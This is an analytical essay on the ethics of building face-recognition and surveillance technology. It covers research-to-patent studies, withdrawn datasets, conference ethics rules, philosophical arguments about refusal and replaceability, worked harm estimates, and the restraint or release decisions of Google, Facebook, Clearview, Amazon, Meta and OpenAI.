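*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure how often computer-vision research contributes to surveillance. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025. The researchers collected more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the field's most influential conference, and used a citation database to find more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

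They read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. Ninety per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents described ways of extracting data about people, a category that included images of homes, offices and streets. Seventy-one per cent of the papers dealt with human bodies or body parts. None of the 200 documents guaranteed that people would keep control of the data about them.

For the whole collection, the researchers counted any patent that contained at least one of 57 listed words and phrases as a surveillance patent. Among papers cited by patents, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50 per cent for papers from the 1990s to 79 per cent for those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, mostly because patenting in general grew. Papers cited by any patent increased from 664 to 2,327, which would have multiplied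 their number by 3.5 even if the share had stayed at half.

A manual check found that over 99 per cent of the citation links were correct, although the database misses about a fifth of the citations that exist. But a citation proves only that a patent refers to a paper. Inventors cite papers because they built on them, as background, or to show how their own invention differs. Many patents also never become products, so a citation is weak evidence that a particular paper's research has been used to watch anyone.

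The word list is a more serious weakness. It includes "surveillance" and "prisoner", but also "hand", "man", "office" and "ad". Taken literally, the rule would count a patent for a fruit-picking robot that contained the phrase "on the other hand". It would also count a patent for a camera that warns drowsy drivers, because the patent would mention the driver's face. The researchers tested each word on ten randomly chosen patents and dropped unreliable ones, such as "store". Ten is too few, because a word that misleads in one patent out of ten would look fine in all ten about a third of the time. Kalluri and colleagues call their keyword counts lower bounds because, for a small number of patents, they could search only the abstract. The missing text lowers the count, but accidental matches raise it, and the study does not establish which error is larger.

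The 90 per cent figure is also easy to misread, because every paper in the close reading was cited by a patent. It describes research that inventors had taken up, not the whole field. Scimex nevertheless said in its press summary, *Big Brother IS watching you!*, that most computer-vision research is for spying on people.

Patented computer-vision research is mostly about people, and some inventors openly propose uses such as automatic patrols of the American border. Kalluri and colleagues argue that developers cannot excuse such uses as unforeseen misuse, because the documents describe them. That is true of the inventors, but a researcher whose paper an inventor cites ten years later did not write the patent and may never have seen it. Still, anyone who works on recognising people and knows these results can no longer treat surveillance as a remote possibility.

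Researchers can also find out who pays for their conferences. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found documented links to military or surveillance work for 44 per cent, and about 30 per cent of those sponsors did not disclose the links. The 44 per cent includes conglomerates that do only a little such work, and sponsorship does not show that a company used any particular paper. One of their cases is military-funded research on humanitarian mine clearance, which can save villagers' lives and also help an army. A researcher who refused all military money would therefore give up some good work.

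### What researchers can foresee

Sometimes researchers foresee a harmful use quite specifically. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better way to train face recognition on poor photographs. Many developers train a network to keep the templates of different people apart by at least a fixed margin. The new method adjusts the margin for each photograph according to image quality and how clearly the network can already tell that person from the most similar other person. The researchers tested it on faces filmed by drones and surveillance cameras. In one drone test, the network's first guess was right for 65 per cent of images, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier method trained on the same data.

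They write in their ethics statement that the method could help people log in under difficult conditions, but may also strengthen surveillance that limits rights or worsens discrimination. They do not endorse unlawful uses, and they promise to release the code and trained models so that others can check the work. They foresaw the harm and improved a capability that it requires. As a safeguard, they could have described the method without giving everyone a trained model. They are not accomplices of a police force unknown to them, but they bear more responsibility than Viola and Jones. Their disclaimer does little to reduce that responsibility because it binds nobody.

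The task a developer chooses can make the harmful use obvious. In 2018 a Wiley journal published a paper on software that told Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces apart. *The Troubling Future for Facial Recognition Software*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that the Chinese authorities use facial recognition to track the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2019 four researchers asked Wiley to retract the paper. Wiley initially replied that the paper was about a technology, not its application. This reply repeats the neutrality thesis, which is especially weak here because a state that wants to single out an ethnic group needs exactly this classification. Consent from the people photographed would not have answered the objection either, since they could not consent for everyone the software might later pick out.

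The dispute was one reason *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in facial recognition, computer vision and AI in 2020. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports that 71 per cent thought biometric research on vulnerable populations was or might be unethical, while about a quarter accepted it if participants consented. About 15 per cent thought nobody should research sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or sexual identity. More than 40 per cent wanted a ban on real-time mass surveillance with facial recognition, though most were relatively comfortable with using the technology to unlock phones and in airport checks.

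Two-thirds of the respondents came from Europe and North America, and the survey is now six years old, so it is weak evidence of what researchers in China thought or what anyone thinks today. But it shows that many people in the field were already worried about how others would use their work, though they disagreed about what to do about it. *Nature*'s accompanying article suggested that conferences avoid sponsors accused of enabling human rights abuses, while Anil Jain, a leading biometrics researcher, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange".

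### Data that nobody can recall

A researcher who has released a dataset cannot take it back the way a company can stop supplying a customer. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about ten million photographs of 100,000 people, collected from the web without their consent. Microsoft removed it from its website in June 2019 and told the *Financial Times* that this was "because the research challenge is over", according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020). By then a group at Imperial College London was offering a cleaned version for a competition. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that the original also remained on a file-sharing site, where people kept downloading it.

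Something similar happened to DukeMTMC, a dataset of footage from eight cameras that filmed people on Duke University's campus in 2014 without their consent. Its creators withdrew it in June 2019 after a report in the *Financial Times*. But *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) says that people could still download it and its derivatives, and that it is nearly impossible to control a dataset after releasing it openly.

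*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and identified derivative datasets as one source of ethical problems. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* reports that researchers had built at least 20 further datasets from Labeled Faces in the Wild alone. A derivative usually has a new name and host, so someone can use it without knowing that the creators withdrew the original.

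Withdrawing a dataset may reduce its use somewhat. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. But the researchers searched for the dataset by name, which would tend to miss projects that used a derivative. Babnik and colleagues trained on derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M in 2026 and said they did so to allow a fair comparison with earlier work. Their best results on drone images came from a different collection, so they didn't need the withdrawn photographs for accuracy. *How Private is Private?* (October 2026) used one of the same derivatives to evaluate software that hides people's identities, so research meant to protect privacy now relies on these photographs too.

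*Multimodal datasets* (2021) questions whether retraction is the right answer, because researchers went on using withdrawn datasets hundreds of times and closing a dataset does little about the problems that led to its withdrawal. Withdrawal ends the creators' own part in spreading the data, but researchers who want to limit misuse have to act before release. They could train on artificial faces, which *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) argues can now compete with real ones. This would avoid using photographs of real people, but the finished software could still identify strangers in a crowd.

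### What conferences require

Peer review happens before publication, so it is an obvious place for a safeguard. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors for a section on the broader impact of their work. Requirements now differ between conferences.

In 2025, the main conference on face and gesture recognition adopted one of the stricter rules. FG 2025's *Ethical Impact Statement Guidelines* required every main-track paper to describe its risks, the steps taken to reduce them, and why the benefits outweighed the remaining risks. Reviewers could recommend rejecting papers that did not. The guidelines also explain that approval from a university ethics board is not enough, because such boards usually protect the people who take part in a study, not those affected by the resulting product. FG 2026 requires less. Its *Call for Papers* asks all authors to complete a checklist,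 but they must include a statement in the paper only if their answers show that one is needed.

The large general conferences are milder still. CVPR urged its 2026 authors to consult its ethics guidelines. ECCV, the European conference, "invited" its 2026 authors to think about harms such as weapons and bulk surveillance, and expected them to discuss any that were significant. Its organisers can reject a paper with grave ethical problems but expect to do so only in exceptional circumstances. They tell authors not to use the version of DukeMTMC for re-identifying people. They also advise authors to replace a harmful application that is incidental to the method, for example by classifying birds instead of ethnic groups. This advice would not have helped with the 2018 paper on Uyghur faces, because ethnicity was its subject.

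These rules require authors to think about misuse and sometimes to write about it, but seldom require them to refrain from anything. Babnik and colleagues, for example, present a method for recognising faces from drones alongside an ethics statement that follows the 2025 guidelines heading by heading. Disclosure does help establish responsibility, because authors who have described a danger in print cannot later say that nobody could have foreseen it.

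### Redmon's decision

Joseph Redmon decided to stop doing computer vision research. As a graduate student at the University of Washington, he co-created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), software that finds and labels objects in images fast enough to work on live video. His 2018 paper on its third version ended with a sarcastic passage about the companies and armed forces that paid for such research (quoted in Clark, 2018, *ImportAI 88*). He added that researchers should at least consider the harm their work might do and try to reduce it: "We owe the world that much" (quoted in The Decoder, *Well-known AI researcher quits*).

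In February 2020, during an argument on Twitter about the new NeurIPS rule, Redmon wrote that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) gives his reasons as military applications and privacy. He said he had loved the work, but these concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore" (quoted in *Code No Evil*).

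Two months later other researchers published a fourth version of YOLO. Redmon's departure may have slowed the work a little, but it did not stop it. He has since returned to the field. According to his website, he now works at the research institute Ai2 on models that analyse observations of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups, and he presented a paper on them at CVPR in 2026. Models that interpret satellite images could also interest an army, so he has not escaped dual use, but he has chosen a project whose most likely users he can defend.

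### George and the laboratory

Other people built the fourth version of YOLO when Redmon would not, as the replaceability argument would lead us to expect. The best-known test of that argument comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with poor health and a young family, cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such weapons, the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on with or without him, and that the other candidate would pursue the research with much more zeal.

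If only the outcome matters, George should accept the job. His family would have an income and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores an important fact, that George himself would be developing the weapons. People have a special responsibility for what they do, as distinct from what they fail to stop others from doing. George's opposition to these weapons is also among the commitments that make his life his own. If he must drop it whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the better outcome, his actions no longer express his own convictions, and he loses what Williams called integrity.

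Integrity explains why Redmon's decision could make sense even if YOLO continued without him, but it has limits as a general defence of refusal. It concerns the refuser's own conduct, and the people a weapon kills may not care who designed it. Jonathan Glover pressed this objection in 1975 in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He discussed a principle from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a person should not let evil come into the world through him, even if it comes anyway. Glover worried that someone who follows this principle whatever the consequences puts his own moral purity before other people's lives.

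But Glover did not think that "it makes no difference" was a good excuse in general. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit steals one bowl, each plainly harms one villager. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, no villager could notice what any one bandit has taken, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even though no one can perceive the difference he makes.

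Much research resembles the second raid. According to ECCV's guidelines, real-world effects often come from the combined progress of many papers, which makes them hard to attribute to any one paper. A paper that improves recognition slightly may not noticeably harm anyone, but a thousand such papers can make it possible to identify everyone in a public square. The researchers cannot all be innocent just because each contribution was small.

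In the bean case, a bandit who stays at home leaves every villager one bean better off, but if George declines the job, another chemist takes it. Whether refusing reduces the harm in a case like George's depends on how likely a replacement is and how soon one would start.

### How much does refusal prevent?

Suppose that a surveillance system would do 100 units of harm a year for ten years, and that there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival would ship it one year later if its developer refused to build it. If no rival appears, refusal prevents all 1,000 units. If one does, it prevents the first year's 100. The expected harm prevented is

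0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 280

This is much less than 1,000 but well above zero. Refusal leaves the amount of harm unchanged only if an equally harmful replacement is certain and immediate. Other assumptions give quite different answers.

| Assumption | Harm prevented by refusing |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of a rival after one year | 280 |
| A rival is certain after one year | 100 |
| 80% chance, but the rival's system also runs for ten full years | 200 |
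| 80% chance, and the rival's system does 150 units a year for nine years | −80 |
| An engineer resigns; 99% chance that the employer replaces her after one month | about 18 |

The negative figure corresponds to the older chemist's point about the zealous candidate. Refusal can make things worse if the rival is bad enough, but in this example the rival's system would have to do about 39 per cent more harm a year. Developers have an interest in believing that their rivals would do more harm, so they should want good evidence before they believe it.

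The calculation also leaves out benefits. If the system would be used to catch rapists as well as intimidate protesters, refusal also delays or prevents those arrests, so the units should stand for harm minus benefit. Some people would deny that benefits to one group can cancel wrongs to another.

We could know exactly how much harm refusing would prevent and still not know how much blame the developer deserves. A hired killer cannot excuse himself by proving that another killer would have done the job for the same fee, because he is still the one who killed the victim. Similarly, a developer who builds the system contributes to 1,000 units of harm, even if refusing would have prevented only 280. The 280 is relevant to deciding what would do the most good, and the 1,000 to judging what the developer has taken part in.

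### Refusing together

A firm's refusal prevents more harm when other firms also refuse. Suppose the 80 per cent chance that a rival builds the system comes from five firms, each with an independent chance of about 27.5 per cent of building it. If two of the five also refuse, the chance that one of the other three builds it falls to about 62 per cent, and the expected harm prevented rises from 280 to about 443. If all five refuse, it rises to 1,000. A firm that considers only its own refusal will therefore underestimate how much harm it could prevent by persuading others to refuse.

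In practice, one firm's decision affects the others'. When two competitors leave a market, the remaining firms stand to earn more, so one of them may become more likely to build the technology. The problem is weaker among researchers, because a published method brings them more reputation than revenue, and their field can remove much of that reward by coming to regard the work as disreputable. Abeba Birhane, one of Kalluri's co-authors, suggests in a statement from Trinity College Dublin that computer-vision researchers exercise a right to conscientious objection, protest collectively and cancel surveillance projects. Acting collectively matters most for prevention, because an employer may have no one to replace the specialists on a project if they all object. A lone objector keeps her integrity but delays the project by perhaps a month.

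### Staying to shape the result

Some developers argue, to the contrary, that responsible people should stay in because otherwise careless people will build the systems. On the same numbers, a company whose refusal would prevent 280 of 1,000 units would have to make its system at least 28 per cent less harmful to do as much good by building it as by refusing. For the engineer whose resignation would prevent about 18 units, the threshold is less than 2 per cent. The argument for staying is therefore much stronger for an employee who is easy to replace than for a company with few rivals.

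It still requires that the engineer be able to change something. The older chemist wanted George in the laboratory because George would work slowly, but an engineer who works slowly is unlikely to win much say over the design. One who works well may gain influence but also bring the launch forward, and in this example six more months of use would add 50 units of harm. Her presence may also reassure colleagues and customers that someone responsible has approved the product. She would do well to decide in advance what would make her leave, such as an order to remove the limit on a watchlist's length, because each small concession makes the next one easier to accept.

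How much an insider can improve a system also depends on the kind of system. Engineers who work on a live camera with a watchlist help choose its match threshold and built-in limits, so they can affect how much harm the police do with it. They can do much less to improve a database that can name almost anyone, because the collection itself is the danger, or a product that claims to detect criminals by their faces, because no setting makes the claim true.

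## What happened when companies refused to build?

Several large companies have built face recognition and then refused to release it, or sold it and then stopped. Their decisions help test the replaceability argument, because other firms have since had years to take their place.

Speaking about facial recognition at a conference in May 2011, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*. The software named the people in a picture of a room. Schmidt said in the Star Tribune that it had a 50 per cent chance of recognising someone photographed from the front if at least 13 pictures of that person were online.

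Schmidt's reasons were partly ethical and partly commercial. Spak (2011), in *Google*, reports that he thought a face database would be "crossing the creepy line" and expected some other company to cross it. He also worried that popular use of face recognition would provoke governments into passing sweeping laws, according to *Schmidt* (2011), a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Google had angered users in 2010, when its social network Buzz made public whom they emailed most. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reports that after such criticism the company put off face recognition until it had done more testing. These commercial worries might have led a company to hold back even without a moral objection.

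In 2011 Google gave up only one facial recognition product, a search that names strangers. Its photo service began grouping pictures by face in 2015, and its Nest home cameras later gained the ability to recognise visitors.

Facebook made a similar tool and kept it inside the company. Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter, revealed in 2023 that Facebook engineers had demonstrated it in 2017 using a phone fixed to a hat. The phone spoke the name of the person the wearer was looking at. According to IAPP, Andrew Bosworth, now Meta's chief technology officer, called such an ability "hugely controversial" in a 2021 internal meeting and said the company needed to debate it with the public. But the company had not disclosed the demonstration, so the public could hardly take part in that debate.

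### The company that did not hold back

Clearview AI, founded in 2017, built the kind of face-search tool that Google and Facebook had withheld. One founder, Hoan Ton-That, was a programmer with no background in face recognition who relied heavily on published research. The company copied photographs from sites such as Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and Venmo. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and receives other pictures of the same person, with links to the source pages, which often give the person's name.

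Clearview's collection of faces grew quickly. Hill told an EFF podcast that the company had 3 billion faces in January 2020 and later 30 billion, and said it was adding about 75 million images a day. By January 2024 it was advertising more than 40 billion, according to Reason (2024). More than 600 police agencies had begun using the service by early 2020, although that is also the company's own count, which Hornyak repeats in a review of Hill's book *Your Face Belongs to Us*. Most people in the collection did not know it existed.

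Clearview defends its scraping by comparing itself to Google, which also catalogues public web pages without asking the people on them. The comparison is fair as far as copying goes, but someone who types a name into Google already knows whom they are looking for, while Clearview's customer starts with a face and learns the name. Posting a photograph publicly did not use to let strangers identify the person in it this way, so people who posted one cannot be said to have accepted that consequence.

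Clearview could also monitor its customers' searches. When a Texas detective agreed to run Hill's photograph as a test, the company's support staff called him within seconds to ask why he was searching for a reporter, according to the New Statesman. Such monitoring could help catch officers who abuse the system, but in this case Clearview used it to find out who was investigating the company.

Hill interviewed many of the researchers whose work made Clearview possible. In a talk published by UVA Law, she said everyone in the chain had assumed somebody else would deal with the social consequences once the technology worked. She cited Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb that people go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet" and argue about it afterwards. Google and Facebook held back at the last stage, but they had contributed to the earlier ones. Facebook published the 2014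 neural network described at the start, and its users' public photographs later became part of Clearview's collection.

Clearview sells mainly to the police. PimEyes, which two Polish programmers started in 2017, sells face search to anyone with a credit card. At a Harvard event, Hill uploaded a picture of herself and got back more than a dozen others, all of her, according to Harvard University (2023). The results are not always accurate, and Michigan Public (2023) shows a search that returned unrelated people. PimEyes says its purpose is to help people monitor their own pictures online. Critics say that stalkers use it and that it has collected countless images of children. Customers do not have to prove that a face is their own, so the stated purpose does very little to limit whom they search for.

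From 2016, FindFace let Russians search profile pictures on the social network VKontakte, and some users promptly exposed women who worked in pornography. In 2024, two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes and a language model, and could learn the names of strangers on the underground. They did not release their code, but they had built roughly what Facebook had demonstrated with a hat-mounted device and declined to sell.

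### What each company gave up

The later refusals are narrower than the headlines about them suggested.

| Company and year | What it stopped or declined | What it kept or did later |
|---|---|---|
| Affectiva, 2011 | An investment tied to surveillance | Went on selling emotion inference to advertisers and carmakers |
| IBM, 2020 | General-purpose face recognition products | Won a contract in 2023 for the British Home Office's biometric matching |
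| Amazon, 2020 | Police use of its face comparison service in criminal investigations | Added face recognition to Ring doorbells in 2025 |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Sales to American police departments, until a federal law exists | Wrote a similar ban into the terms of its OpenAI-based service in 2024 |
| Facebook, 2021 | Recognising users in photographs | Resumed face matching in 2024, to catch fraudulent advertisements |
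| Microsoft, 2022 | Inferring emotion, gender and age for general customers | Kept some of these abilities for Seeing AI, its app for blind people |

Affectiva, a spinoff from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the most to lose by refusing. Its co-founder Rana el Kaliouby has said that the investment arm of an intelligence agency offered $40 million when Affectiva was short of money. Her account flatters the company, but she had a real reason to accept. Affectiva rejected that kind of customer but still accepted the theory that software can read emotions from faces. Smart Eye, which makes driver-monitoring systems, bought Affectiva in 2021.

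IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their decisions within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM's chief executive wrote to Congress that the company opposed using the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. When reporters asked about the £54.7 million Home Office contract three years later, IBM replied that the system was not general-purpose and could not process video. That is consistent with the letter's wording, but probably not with how many readers understood it.

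Amazon originally promised to pause police use of its facial recognition software for one year, then extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft was an important supplier to the police, who could still buy from specialists such as NEC and Idemia or subscribe to Clearview. The companies' decisions therefore did little to reduce police access to the technology. They may have mattered more as a signal, since legislators could now point out that even the sellers wanted rules.

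Microsoft's 2022 decision to stop offering emotion inference was different because it rested partly on doubts about the technology's validity. The company cited the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are and the difficulty of generalising from facial expressions across people and cultures. It gave existing customers a year to stop using the feature. Amazon and other rivals continued to offer emotion labels.

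Facebook's shutdown affected more people than any other. The company deleted more than a billion face templates, according to Gizmodo, and stopped automatically suggesting whom to tag. But it kept the matching software and said at the time that it still saw uses for face recognition.

### Recognition at the front door

Amazon launched Familiar Faces for its Ring doorbells in the United States in December 2025. Owners label faces the camera has seen and then get alerts such as "Dad is at the door" instead of a notice that a person is there. The Russian technology site Ferra.ru (2026) reports that Amazon has said it encrypts the face data, doesn't share it and deletes unidentified faces after 30 days.

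The owner has agreed to this without the visitor's consent. In June 2026 a Virginia resident brought a proposed class action against Amazon (Hale, 2026, *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*). The complaint alleges that the doorbells scan and store the faces of passers-by (Levine, 2026, *Amazon Ring 'Familiar Faces' Facial Recognition Class Action*). Google faces similar claims over its Nest cameras. A court has combined three of these claims into one case, which had not been settled by early October (Levine, 2026, *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*).

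Amazon asked the court in September to dismiss the Ring case. It argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs have not shown that a doorbell processed their own faces, and that they cannot use general state laws to create biometric rights that legislators never granted (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). The second argument raises a real legal question. The first is hard for anyone in the plaintiffs' position to answer, because a person walking up a path can't tell whether the doorbell's facial recognition is switched on or what it has stored.

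These doorbells reduce people's obscurity much less than Clearview does, because a householder can use them to name only people they already know. The effect is greater on people who visit many homes. *Your Face on File* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one door in ten had such a camera, a driver would pass 15 a day, and any of them could keep a template of her face. She could hardly avoid this without giving up her job. Nobody can follow her along the street with 15 separate household lists, but anyone who could search them together would have a record of her movements.

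Amazon's promise did not cover any of this because it applied only to police customers. Competitors are also developing similar products. In October 2026, Apple announced its own cameras and doorbell with familiar-face recognition, according to SmarterArticles.

### Meta's glasses

In 2025 The Information reported that Meta was working on face recognition for its Ray-Ban glasses. 404 Media's *Well, Well, Well* pointed out that large firms had been able to build this technology but had chosen not to release it. In February 2026 the *New York Times* obtained an internal memo about the launch. The memo, quoted by FlowingData (2026), proposed releasing the feature in a "dynamic political environment", when "many civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be busy with other matters.

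According to Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*, Meta had considered one version that would recognise only the wearer's existing contacts on its services and another that would recognise anyone with a public profile on its platforms. The first is close to an address book with pictures. The second would be like Clearview for consumers, except that Meta would not have to scrape anything.

Meta said in April that it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before releasing any face-recognition feature for its smart glasses. By then it had been sending parts of the system to customers' phones for about three months. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* found them in an app with more than 50 million downloads, under the internal name NameTag. On the same day in June, a security researcher published *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition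 pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026). When the researcher ran the software on a test photograph, it found the face, turned it into a template of 2,048 numbers, searched a list on the phone and displayed a message that it had recognised someone.

The analysis shows a working system that Meta had not switched on. Buchodi acknowledged that ordinary users could not see the feature, that the screen the message should have opened was missing, and that there was no sign of Meta sending identities to the test account.

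Meta's spokesman responded that "the feature does not exist", which is defensible only if a feature is something customers can use. A day after the first report, the company released a version of the app without the software, WIRED reported. Meta would not say why. In *VICTORY*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credit public outcry, and the timing makes that very likely. Pressure had been building since the leak. In the spring, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) had joined 63 other groups in a letter opposing the plan, and two senators had demanded answers (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*).

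Despite the removal, Bosworth confirmed in July that Meta was still exploring face recognition for people the wearer has already met, Social Media Today reports. He said that blind users' most common request was to know which of their acquaintances were in the room, and that veterans with brain injuries wanted help remembering people. He also said he would use the feature at parties. The wearer's glasses would store each introduction locally, without a central database.

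This kind of recognition aid is easy to defend if Meta builds only that, but there is some reason to doubt that it will. According to WIRED, the June software also cropped faces it could not recognise and stored them for later processing, which an aid for recognising friends doesn't need to do. Meta had also declined to answer when WIRED asked whether the tool was for blind people.

*Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a patent application, published in August, for recognising people at an event and assembling clips of them into a highlight reel. Companies patent many things they never sell, so this is weak evidence that Meta plans to sell this feature. Governments have begun to react all the same. *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Norway is considering restrictions.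 *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that at the start of December, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain were asking for a common European position.

Customers are less worried than governments. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) reports that sales of Meta's camera glasses have risen despite the backlash. Meta added glasses without cameras to its range in September but, according to the report, began developing them before the backlash started.

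### How many years did restraint buy?

The delay due to restraint is the time between when a product would have arrived if nobody had held back and when it did arrive. The first date is a guess. Google's 2011 tool recognised at best half the people it was shown, so restraint can't explain the whole delay since then. We can assume instead that a company with billions of labelled photographs could have launched a good face search in 2014 or 2015, once neural networks had made matching much more accurate.

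On that assumption, restraint delayed face search by one or two years for Russians, until FindFace, and by two or three years for everyone else, until PimEyes. American police were using Clearview by 2019, four or five years after the assumed date. Face search in a mass-market product has already been delayed by 11 or 12 years, because Meta, the leading maker of smart glasses, still has not released it.

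The replaceability argument was correct that somebody else would build face search, but refusing still had a point, because PimEyes reaches far fewer people than a button in Facebook's app would have. In the last section's invented example, a system does 100 units of harm a year for ten years. If a rival with an equally harmful system is certain to appear after four years, refusing prevents 400 of the 1,000 units. If the rival's system does only a tenth as much harm each year, refusing prevents 940. Of those 940 units, 540 are prevented because the rival is smaller, a factor that debates about whether "someone else will build it" tend to leave out.

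Legal pressure contributed to the outcomes in these figures, so they can't all be credited to restraint. Facebook's shutdown in 2021 followed a $5 billion settlement with the federal government in 2019 that dealt partly with face recognition. Months before the shutdown, a court also approved a $650 million settlement with users in Illinois, where companies need consent to collect biometric data. Texas later obtained $1.4 billion. (Chase Tactical's *Meta Quietly Added Facial-Recognition Tech to Smart Glasses* gives both sums.) The first two settlements were reason enough for Facebook to give up tagging suggestions, even if its views had not changed.

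The doorbells offer a cleaner comparison, because Amazon and Google have switched off familiar-face recognition in Illinois but sell it in most other states. Their engineers, executives and principles are the same in both places, so the difference must come from the law. This suggests that legal liability restrains a company more reliably than its own scruples do when the market is competitive and the technology is already on sale elsewhere. Schmidt's misgivings in 2011 may still have been sincere.

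Restraint may even have delayed legislation. Schmidt feared that a popular face search tool would bring sweeping laws, and he was probably right that Congress would have found it harder to ignore a tool on every phone than one that a few hundred police agencies used quietly. By keeping their tools private, Google and Facebook spared the public some harm but also took away its clearest reason to act. The extra time was valuable only to the extent that somebody used it, and the United States still has no federal law on the subject.

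### When nobody decides to build it

A company can decline to make a face search engine because somebody has to collect the faces and design the product. A general-purpose model can learn to recognize people without anyone making such an obvious decision. Developers train these models on huge numbers of web pictures, many with captions that name the people shown. A model that learns to connect pictures with words will connect some faces with names, just as it connects the Eiffel Tower with Paris.

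OpenAI faced this problem when it enabled GPT-4 to interpret images. Before the general release, it tested the model with Be My Eyes, an app that describes a blind user's surroundings. Hill reported in July 2023 that the model could recognise some public figures, and that OpenAI was worried about what the model might say about people's faces. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, had enjoyed being told what people looked like, but the app later began to reply that it had hidden the faces for privacy reasons. Mosen objected that the app was withholding information any sighted person could have.

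The GPT-4V system card, the safety document OpenAI published that September, describes the solution, which was to train the model to refuse. OpenAI tested the model on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees. After the training, the model declined to identify people more than 98 per cent of the time, and its accuracy in naming them fell to zero. Both figures come from OpenAI's own tests. They measure what the model said, and a model can decline to give a name it has learned.

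The same issue arose with voices a year later. The GPT-4o system card (2024) reports that an early version of the model refused 83 per cent of the requests to identify a speaker that it should have refused, and the released version refused 98 per cent. OpenAI also trained the model not to guess a speaker's intelligence, personality or religion from the voice, and to answer cautiously about things a voice does reveal, such as an accent. On tests of these inferences, the share of correct responses rose from 60 to 84 per cent, which still left about one in six wrong. Deciding which inferences a voice supports requires more judgment than following the fairly simple rule of refusing to name a speaker.

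The companies back up this training with rules for customers. The usage policies OpenAI put into effect in October 2025 forbid building face recognition databases without consent and identifying people in public in real time. They also forbid inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic has told developers that its Claude models will refuse to name people from their faces, and its usage policy restricts emotion recognition to medical and safety purposes.

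Datta and colleagues found that image models refuse to say who is gay but will make a face "look" gay. The refusals were also inconsistent. On a second version of the question about sexual orientation, the refusal rate fell to 92 per cent for Google's model and 91 per cent for OpenAI's. OpenAI's image model treated identical editing requests inconsistently, and refused more often when requests mentioned Asian or Hispanic people than when they mentioned Black or white people. That last difference was probably unintentional. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to the newest systems, but they are a good reason not to rely on refusals to block every such request.

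People's emotions are less well protected than their identities. A model that describes photographs for blind people needs to say when someone is smiling or looks upset, and banning such descriptions would make it much less useful. But an employer who wanted to score call-centre staff on their expressions would need little more than that. When Microsoft withdrew its emotion product in 2022, customers had to find another specialist vendor or train their own model. Today they could probably get similar labels by asking a general-purpose model. The main obstacle would be a clause in the terms of service, which works only if the provider notices the breach, and a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't see how people use it.

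### Is holding a tool back the same as not building it?

In 2018, Facebook had a device that could name a woman walking through a city, but nobody outside the company could use it. For her, the effect was the same as if Facebook had never built it. If only the harm done so far counts, withholding a tool is as good as not building it.

A company that never built a tool is further from releasing it than one that built it and held it back. Starting from nothing takes months of work by many people, any of whom might object, resign or talk to a reporter. NameTag was already on the phones, and Meta would mainly have had to finish it and switch it on. A company also has to keep guarding a tool it has built, because a thief can steal it, a government can demand it or a new owner can sell it.

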